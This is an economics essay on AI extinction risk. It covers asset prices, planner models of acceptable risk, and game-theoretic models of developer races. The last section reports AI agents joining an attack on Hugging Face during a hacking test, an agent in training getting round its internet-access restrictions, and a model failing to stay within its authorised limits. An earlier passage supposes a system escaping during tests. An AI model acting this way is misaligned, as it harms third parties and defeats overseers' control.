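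Andrews and Farboodi infer that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to see extreme outcomes, including extinction and an end to scarcity, as less likely. They find no sign that changes in uncertainty about growth explain the result. If θ is 1, a 0.1 percentage point fall in a long-term yield would correspond to annual growth 0.1 points slower, or to a yearly chance of extinction 0.1 points lower.

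There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these surprising results. A release should move yields only to the extent that it differs from what investors expected, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected a better one. There were also few major releases in those two years, and much larger forces were moving bond prices. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected American bonds rose from about −1 per cent at the end of 2021 to about 2.5 per cent in October 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. That is a bigger change than a 20 per cent chance of extinction produces in the table.

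AI could also push interest rates down. The formula treats everyone as one person who shares in the growth, but if the gains go mostly to rich households that save a lot, there is more money to lend. For this reason, full employment might eventually require rates below zero in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more too. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive, widely shared growth soon, but much weaker evidence that they don't expect a boom that benefits only a few.

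### Why extinction has no price

More recently, Anthropic sold shares in its listing at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026. Investors had just received 93 pages of warnings, and the high price could mean that they did not believe the most serious one.

The price doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose three investors are choosing between an Anthropic share and a safe bond. The first expects no disaster and thinks the share is worth $111.50. The second sees a 20 per cent chance that a government will seize the AI companies without compensation. The bond would survive a seizure, so this investor will pay $111.50 only if the share is worth about $139 without one. The third agrees with the first about Anthropic's business but sees a 20 per cent chance that everyone will die. That would make the bond worthless too, so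 this investor will also pay $111.50.

thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's own debt, which has a credit rating one notch below investment grade and, in its riskier form, yields about 8.5 per cent. The blogger thinks the shares are a much better buy, and notes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". The high yield compensates lenders for the chance that Anthropic fails while they are alive to regret it.

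In finance theory, the price of any claim is a sum over possible futures:

price = sum of (probability × value of an extra dollar × payment)

For extinction, the last two terms are zero for every investor, so the probability drops out, however large it is. A contract that promised $1 million on the day humanity died out would be worth nothing even to someone certain it would happen, so a market in such contracts could not reveal what its traders believed.

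People who expect extinction can borrow money and spend it now, hoping never to repay it. This borrowing could affect interest rates, but it is a poor way to bet. Banks limit how much they lend to people who plan to spend it all, and anyone who turns out to be wrong has to repay the debt with interest. Market prices also become more accurate partly because traders who are right, for example about a bankruptcy, get richer and can place larger bets next time. This can't happen with a correct bet on extinction, because no one would be left to collect.

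Even if enough people did borrow and spend, an observer could not tell why from the interest rate alone, because impatience and the chance of extinction affect the rate in the same way in the formula. A 20 per cent chance of extinction over ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year, raises the rate by about as much as an equal rise in impatience. A real rate of 5.3 per cent could therefore mean either that lenders feared extinction or that they wanted to spend their money sooner.

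## How much risk the gains can justify

No market puts a price on extinction, so a society that wants to know how much risk to accept for the gains from AI has to work it out. Economists usually do this for an imaginary planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses, which no developer does. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes the planner's goal as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

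Here u(c_t) is people's welfare at time t when they consume c_t, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare. The survival term S_t is one while humanity exists and zero afterwards, so years after extinction add nothing. The integral adds up discounted welfare over the whole future, and E averages over possible futures.

### Why income is a poor guide

A present value of income can also account for the risk of extinction, but it makes that risk look minor. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction adds a percentage point to the discount rate, raising it from 5 to 6 per cent in Russell's calculation. The total then falls by one-sixth, from $13.5 quadrillion to $11.25 quadrillion, even though humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century.

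The same test can justify far greater risks. Suppose AI raises world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, as Russell imagines, but brings a 25 per cent chance of extinction every year. Adding that risk to a 5 per cent discount rate makes the income worth $750 trillion ÷ 0.30, or $2.5 quadrillion. Continuing safely with today's output is worth $76 trillion ÷ 0.05, or $1.5 quadrillion. A planner who looked only at income would choose AI, although humanity would have about a 6 per cent chance of surviving ten years.

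The calculation goes wrong mainly because it counts a death only as lost income, and people value their lives at much more than that. If people will pay $10,000 on average to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million, which is about what American government agencies assume. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) spreads this over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left and gets about $250,000 for a year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

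### A cut-off for a single gamble

The planner also needs to know how much better life gets as people grow richer. This depends on risk aversion, the θ of the interest-rate formula. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about θ per cent. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if θ is 1, the case economists call logarithmic utility, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

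Set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at zero. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the utility of a year is

- 6 + ln c when θ is 1;
- 7 − 1/c when θ is 2.

Both formulas give 6 today. If consumption rises tenfold, they give 8.3 and 6.9. Now suppose that AI either kills everyone at once, with probability δ, or raises consumption tenfold for good. The planner should accept if

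(1 − δ) × u(10) > u(1)

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 28 per cent (1 − 6/8.3) with logarithmic utility and 13 per cent (1 − 6/6.9) when θ is 2. The table repeats the calculation for other gains. The first two rows treat the GDP gains from the modest and extreme Anthropic scenarios as gains in consumption.

| Rise in consumption | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
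| 32.4% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Twofold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 7.7% |

For a small gain, the acceptable risk is about a sixth of the gain at any level of risk aversion. Risk aversion matters a great deal for very large gains. When θ is 2, utility can't exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth can't justify a risk above 14.3 per cent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a planner who used it would take almost any chance of killing everyone in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who study such questions assume a θ above 1.

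Poor people have more to gain from the same gamble. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 26 per cent for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6.5 per cent. Most people in the world consume far less than the average American, so a cut-off based on American figures is probably too low for them, though it may be too high for richer people, such as those who run AI companies.

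The danger could also build up for as long as the AI runs. In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, another year of growth adds $4,000 to every later year. If each of those years is valued at $240,000, a 1 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $2,400 per year, which is less than the gain. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to $4,800, and society should never switch the AI on.

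If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, reaching that point takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When θ is 2, it takes four and a half years, makes people 57 per cent richer and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up both yearly risks as illustrations. The model also assumes that society can switch the AI off and keep all its gains, which may not be possible.

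### Ordinary growth and longer lives

The cut-offs in the table assume that consumption would not grow without AI. If it would grow by 2 per cent a year anyway, AI only makes the gains arrive sooner. Jones's second model includes this growth and a discount rate of 2 per cent, half for impatience and half for the chance of dying in any year. When θ is 2, the highest risk that unlimited wealth could justify then falls from 14.3 to 7.1 per cent.

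Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

| | θ = 1.01 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year and longer lives | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
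| Unlimited wealth and longer lives | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When risk aversion (θ) is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, a life with a 1 per cent yearly chance of death is worth 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years. Halving the chance of death raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25 per cent risk of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50, so longer lives can justify a risk of about 25 per cent even if nobody gets any richer. Risk aversion hardly matters here, because an extra year doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does.

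In Jones's results, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI does not lengthen lives, but more if it does. When Jones reduces the discount rate, the cut-off for unlimited wealth with θ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without longer lives, but rises to 91 per cent with them.

Jones explains this surprising result by imagining a world that will last 10,000 years and has a million births a year. Without AI, people live for 100 years on average and the population is 100 million. With AI, they live for 200 years and the population is 200 million. A planner who doesn't discount the future counts twice as many years of life with AI, and so would accept a risk of extinction of nearly one-half.

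But this assumes that lives would never get longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would have the same effect a century later, the world without AI would contain about 1,990 billion years of life, compared with 2,000 billion with AI, and the acceptable risk would be only half a per cent. The high cut-offs for a patient planner therefore depend on AI being the only way to lengthen lives. An impatient planner has more reason to want longer lives a century sooner.

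### Why one model rejects almost any risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers people. They assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over high-level decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise limit it. In their preferred case, θ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year.

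| How extinction could come | When the planner accepts AI |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the takeover | If the chance is below 0.28% |
| Certainly, but at a later date | If that date is at least 196 years away |
| After 50 years, because the AI can't correct its goals | If the chance is below 1.2% |
| Through a yearly risk that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

The third row also includes a 0.003 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The first two rows express almost the same condition, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after year 196 has about 0.28 per cent of the total weight. A planner can accept certain extinction in two centuries without being reckless by the model's standards, because people living after that carry very little weight in it.

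The cut-off for immediate extinction falls to about 0.001 per cent when θ is 2 and rises to 45 per cent with logarithmic utility. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the result depends heavily on risk aversion and that, for realistic values, a planner should reject AI unless it is almost completely safe.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value placed on a year of life. Jones adjusts his formula so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption at every level of risk aversion (θ). Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put the cost of survival at one dollar a year. It makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $20 million, at θ = 1.5, and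 about 47,000 years' consumption at θ = 2.

If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and the rest of Growiec and Prettner's preferred case is unchanged, the highest acceptable p(doom) rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. A group of superforecasters put p(doom) at 0.38 per cent, which is above the first cut-off but well below the second. Other estimates that Growiec and Prettner quote range from below 0.01 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development).

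One argument for using a value above six is that what people will pay to avoid their own deaths doesn't account for the loss of everyone who could have children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people would think extinction worse. To justify a value of 430, however, the planner would have to think the end of humanity about 70 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Some people do think so because of the future generations that would never exist, but their view concerns whose lives count rather than risk aversion.

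### Whose lives count

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two views of this question. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing.

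Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the second view and considers only people alive today. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people already die every day. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 per cent a year, people could expect to live for another 1,400 years. Launching AI with a probability x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

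(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. People's incomes play no part in the calculation.

The 97 per cent figure depends on a very large medical success and on people caring as much about their thousandth year as about their next one. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If the gain were the full 1,400 years but people discounted the future at 3 per cent, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the cut-off would be about 44 per cent. Both are still high risks, but they are much closer to Jones's figures for longer lives than to 97 per cent.

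The interests of people now alive also conflict. If the gain is 20 extra years of life, someone who expects to live five more years should accept a risk of up to 80 per cent, and someone who expects 60 more should accept up to 25 per cent. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and can't wait as long. But an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren.

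On the total view, the number of future people can outweigh all of this. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue for 1,000 generations as large as the present one, and waiting 50 years would reduce the risk from AI from 10 to 9 per cent. Most people now alive would die during the wait, but the lower risk would save ten future generations on average, so the planner should wait. On Bostrom's view, which leaves the analysis of future generations for later work, the planner should launch at once.

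Discounting can hide this disagreement without settling it. At 5 per cent a year, even a planner who took the total view would give almost no weight to lives a few centuries away. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that, at that rate, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. A lower rate would avoid this, but the planner would still have to decide how many possible people to count.

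### Whether waiting helps

The 97 per cent cut-off compares launching AI now with never launching it. If the launch could be delayed, the decision would depend on how much safer AI would become in the meantime. Suppose that people now alive have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, that the risk from AI is 20 per cent, and that another year of research would reduce that risk to 15 per cent. An average person's chance of benefiting is 80 per cent if AI is launched now and 0.975 × 0.85, or 83 per cent, if it is launched in a year, so waiting is better. If the research would reduce the risk only to 19 per cent, the chance after waiting would be 79 per cent, and launching now would be better.

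Bostrom finds that delaying AI only briefly is best when safety research is very fast, because most of the risk is soon removed, or very slow, because the progress isn't worth waiting for. The best delay is longest when research moves at a speed between these extremes. In his basic model, it is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting the future lengthens the delay when AI only makes lives longer, because people then care less about the distant years they would gain. If AI also makes life much better, discounting can shorten the delay, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

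He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system, because they can then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In some, it is even best to speed up the earlier research. Repeated safety tests make the pause more useful, because the planner can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails.

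This advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. If testing the finished system taught researchers little, or if it escaped during the tests, hurrying to build it would be a mistake. Bostrom also warns that a pause could push development into secret programmes, or let cheap computing power accumulate so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. Better medicine developed without AI would strengthen the case for waiting, because fewer people would die in the meantime. If the death rate from ageing were about to fall by nine-tenths, he thinks a delay of 50 years might be reasonable.

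### Paying for a lower risk

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that companies will build highly capable AI and asks how much of GDP is worth spending to reduce the danger. He reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people, although Jones sees little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount.

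In Jones's main case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care only about themselves. Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP a year across the simulations, though in about a third of them it is best to spend nothing. If people also care about a future population as large as today's, the average rises to 18.4 per cent.

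These percentages look much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. The model seems to count ten years of spending when it calculates the benefit but only one year when it calculates the cost. Correcting this would reduce the best level of spending in the main case to zero for people who care only about themselves. Counting future people as Jones does would triple the benefit, just enough to justify some spending.

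The general argument for spending more still holds despite this problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At those levels, removing a fiftieth of the risk would be enough. The first safety projects could plausibly achieve that, but nobody has good evidence of how much risk a given sum removes.

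Growiec and Prettner find that people should be willing to give up far more. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption for ever to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in that case grows by 30 per cent a year, so the sacrifice only delays reaching any given level of consumption by about seven years.

### Whether faster growth can make people safer

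Growth could also pay for safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that might destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. If so, faster growth could improve the chance of long-term survival by shortening this period, even if it raised the risk for a while.

According to Growiec and Prettner, the yearly chance of extinction in the model is proportional to

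C^ε × x^β

C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. The exponents ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, C rises and increases the risk, but they can lower the risk by reducing x. Humanity survives in the long run only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

People might choose to reduce x because wealth makes safety more valuable compared with consumption. In the formula for θ = 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption today, but 69 years' consumption after consumption rises tenfold. With logarithmic utility, it would then be worth only about eight. High risk aversion therefore makes a planner reluctant to gamble on AI for the sake of wealth, but it also makes a richer society more willing to spend on safety.

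Whether faster growth makes extinction less likely depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose the dangerous period ends when people are four times as rich as now. This takes 70 years at 2 per cent growth and 35 years at 4 per cent. If the risk of extinction is 0.5 per cent a year at either speed, faster growth reduces the total risk from about 30 to 16 per cent. But if doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly risk, the total stays at about 30 per cent, and if it triples the yearly risk, the total rises to about 41 per cent.

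The argument for speed is strongest for dangers that persist for as long as people lack protection, such as engineered diseases. It is weaker for AI if most of the risk comes from a single step, as in Bostrom's models and Jones's second one, because taking that step sooner doesn't make it safer. Faster growth could make the step more dangerous if safety research depends more on time than on money. Richer people would also have to agree to spend their wealth on protection, and Growiec and Prettner warn that a lack of coordination could stop them.

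## Why a developer may deploy at a risk that is bad for everyone

Unlike a planner, who counts everyone's losses, a developer mainly counts its own. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a new system would raise its value by 10 per cent, but releasing it brings a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. For owners who care only about their shares, the company's expected value after the release is 0.99 × $1.1 trillion, or $1.089 trillion, so they gain $89 billion on average. They would accept any risk below about 9 per cent. If each life is valued at $10 million, the 1 per cent risk costs the American public $34 trillion.

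The people who run the company would die too, and this may restrain them more than the share price does. By the formulas in the previous section, with risk aversion (θ) at 2, someone who consumes $4 million a year should accept less than a 0.1 per cent chance of death to double their consumption permanently. A selfish chief executive who believed in the 1 per cent risk would therefore refuse to release the system, even though the shareholders stood to gain.

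Dependence on society can restrain a developer that has no rivals, but this restraint can easily fail. An executive who hoped that AI would add centuries to human life might accept a far higher risk, and one who thought the danger imaginary would ignore it. The restraint also works only if holding back makes the executive safer, which it does not if a competitor is about to release a similar system.

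### A race in which the shared loss cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are both ready to deploy AGI. Formally they are countries, but the arithmetic also works for companies. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their average payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

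V is the prize, π is the chance that the system is safe, S is the follower's share of the prize, and I is what the leader invests. D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

Suppose the investment (I) is 10, the chance of safety (π) is 0.8 and the follower's share (S) of the prize (V) is 0.2. If D is the loss both players suffer when deployment is unsafe, the leader's expected payoff is 0.64V − 0.2D − 10 and the follower's is 0.16V − 0.2D. The expected loss of 0.2D is the same in both roles, so it doesn't affect which one a player prefers. Leading is better whenever 0.48V is more than 10, so deployment starts at a prize of about 20.8, however large the shared loss. In general, the threshold is I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π).

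The table compares this threshold with the prize at which the leader would break even and the prize at which the two players together would break even.

| Loss to each player (D) | Deployment starts | Leader breaks even | Both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 46.9 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 20.8 | 328 | 513 |

If the prize is 40 and the shared loss is 100, the leader expects to lose 4.4 and the follower 13.6. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". This region gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

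The last column counts only the two players. If they are companies, it leaves out everyone else's losses, so the gap between what they do and what would be good for society is far larger than the table shows.

Developers who consider themselves more careful than their rivals have an extra reason to deploy first. Suppose the follower gets no share of the prize, the shared loss from a catastrophe is 100, and a developer thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. Deploying first then reduces the expected loss by 10, which is enough to justify the whole investment. The developer will deploy however small the prize, and the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to deploy first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, though they can't all be running the safest company.

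### When the shared loss still counts

The loss cancels exactly because Tan assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the player waits. If the rival might also hold back, waiting has some chance of preventing the catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys, and suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if neither does. Extending Tan's equations to this case gives a threshold of

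V = (I + (1 − q) × (1 − π) × D) ÷ (π × (1 − S − q × S))

| Chance that the rival deploys (q) | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 21.2 | 24.9 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 24.2 | 60.5 | 423 |
| 50% | 35.7 | 196 | 1,804 |

A very large shared loss therefore deters deployment if there is any real chance that the rival will hold back. Tan's result is right for the last moments of a race that nobody else will stop, but it is too strong for most of the race before then.

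*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models an earlier choice, in which two countries each decide whether to accelerate their AI programme at the expense of safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.25 × (100 − 20), or 20, before subtracting the loss.

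If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the layoff trap. If the cost is 30, a country's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 10 |
| Country accelerates | 50 | 30 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. When the rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss of 30 either way, so the loss doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model. When the rival holds back, the country can avoid the loss by holding back too. It should hold back if it thinks the rival has more than a two-thirds (20/30) chance of doing the same. If the shared loss were 200, a chance above 10 per cent would be enough. A worse catastrophe therefore makes cooperation easier, because each side needs less confidence that the other will hold back.

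In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence has this second structure, which they call a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing usually assume the first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates the advocates' view with a table in which each side gets 3 if neither races, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. The two camps disagree mainly about whether that 4 is too high, as it would be if racing alone brought a substantial chance of losing control of the system.

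When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again every round until one builds AGI, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Both countries then have a long period of ordinary returns to protect, and each can punish the other for accelerating. As AGI gets closer, there is less time left for punishment, so restraint may fail when it matters most. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, also finds that growing existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

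### How much danger makes companies slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each company can speed up or pause at any time and can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means both companies advance only as fast as safety research.

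Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress at full speed raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the yearly risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, it has two cut-offs:

- below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies can't keep up permanent pacing;
- above (1 − g) × α, racing for ever stops being an equilibrium, but pacing still is one.

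Between the two cut-offs, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. If α is 10 per cent a year, β is 6 per cent and safety research moves at half speed, the cut-offs are a 2 per cent and a 5 per cent yearly chance of disaster.

Fear of losing their own profits can therefore make companies careful, but only if the danger is severe. These companies would race at a risk of 1.9 per cent a year, which amounts to about a 17 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if companies also took account of the harm to society.

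Their model fits today's industry better than Tan's does, because developers release new systems every few months and can respond to one another. Tan's model would fit better if a single system could give its owner a permanent lead. Developers who believe such a system is close have the least reason to wait.

### Safety that sells

The risk of ordinary accidents may restrain developers more than the risk of extinction, because an accident harms the company responsible more than its rivals. In Tan's equations, adding a private loss of 50 for a leader whose system proves unsafe raises the deployment threshold from 20.8 to 41.7. This loss doesn't cancel out, because the follower never bears it.

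*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists the usual reasons for companies to expect such losses: customers pay more for products they trust, accidents damage reputations, victims sue, and governments respond with regulation. Like AI developers, drug companies gain from being first to market, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that law and the market make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

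These pressures are probably weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and many of the people it might harm never bought it. Waiting for accidents to expose careless companies works badly if the first serious accident does irreversible harm. AI progress could also outpace courts and regulators. The paper relies on economic theory and experience in other industries, so it doesn't show how much AI customers will pay for safety.

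A survivable accident can also hurt the whole industry, as nuclear accidents did. If one company's failure led governments to ban every company's systems, its rivals would share the loss. In a race, the shared part of the loss would cancel out of a developer's decision to deploy, just as extinction does.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

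1. Each trusts the others to cooperate.
2. They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. A company that cooperates alone loses little.
4. A company that exploits the others' caution gains little.
5. They all lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

The conditions interact. In the RAND example, if a country that held back alone got 20 instead of 10, it would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would also hold back, down from 67 per cent. Close competition makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because a small saving on safety can then decide who leads. But a first mover does not always gain much, because later entrants can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. Developers would have less reason to rush in an industry where later entrants usually caught up.

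### Whether larger gains make sharing more attractive

Drexler (2018), in a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that very large gains should make people less willing to fight over them. A later article of the same name gives the example of two actors dividing the world's resources. If the total is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense, but if it can grow a thousandfold, a secure half is already an enormous gain and taking 90 per cent adds comparatively little.

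Suppose two actors each hold half of today's resources and have logarithmic utility. If they share the expanded resources equally, each has 1,000 times as much as today, a gain of 6.9 units of utility. If they fight and the winner takes 90 per cent, the winner has 1,800 times as much as today, a gain of 7.5 units. If the loser gains nothing from the expansion, an actor should fight only if it has at least a 92 per cent chance of winning.

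But the size of the gain matters here only because fighting puts the gain at risk. If the loser still got 10 per cent of the enlarged total, fighting would be worthwhile at a 73 per cent chance of winning, the same as with a fixed total. The article concedes that logarithmic utility gives a doubling of wealth the same value at any level, but argues that most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim, which now rests on an observation about psychology rather than a result in economics.

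Drexler's argument for a settlement applies better to people than to companies. Shareholders with varied investments value each extra dollar of a company's profit about equally. For them, a 60 per cent chance of 90 per cent of the market is worth more than a guaranteed 50 per cent, even if losing pays nothing. Drexler also accepts that some people want status or power over others, which no expansion can supply to everyone. His argument therefore gives governments and citizens a good reason to prefer a settlement, but it is a weak reason to expect a company to offer one.

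### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The racing models predict this, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause and still stay ahead. The change is weaker evidence about motives, because a company that only wanted the revenue could give the same explanation.

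OpenAI's behaviour fits the models less well. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, about 700 of its AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

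These decisions were costly, and OpenAI's rivals did not wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In the race Tan describes, a company in OpenAI's position would have released its model. Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that people survive, will not slow a race unless they change its rules, but OpenAI did slow down after one.

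However, much of the danger in these cases was to OpenAI itself. Its agents had attacked another company, a senator had opened an investigation, and businesses are unlikely to buy a system that goes beyond its instructions. The pauses are good evidence that developers will stop to avoid their own losses, but not that concern for society's survival would be enough to stop them. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It restricted the model's most dangerous functions but still began releasing it two days later.

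That month, Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him, and they also cite an open letter from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. Their support fits a trust dilemma, in which each company would slow down if the others did. But an executive can support the idea without giving anything up, and critics suspect that limits on development would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

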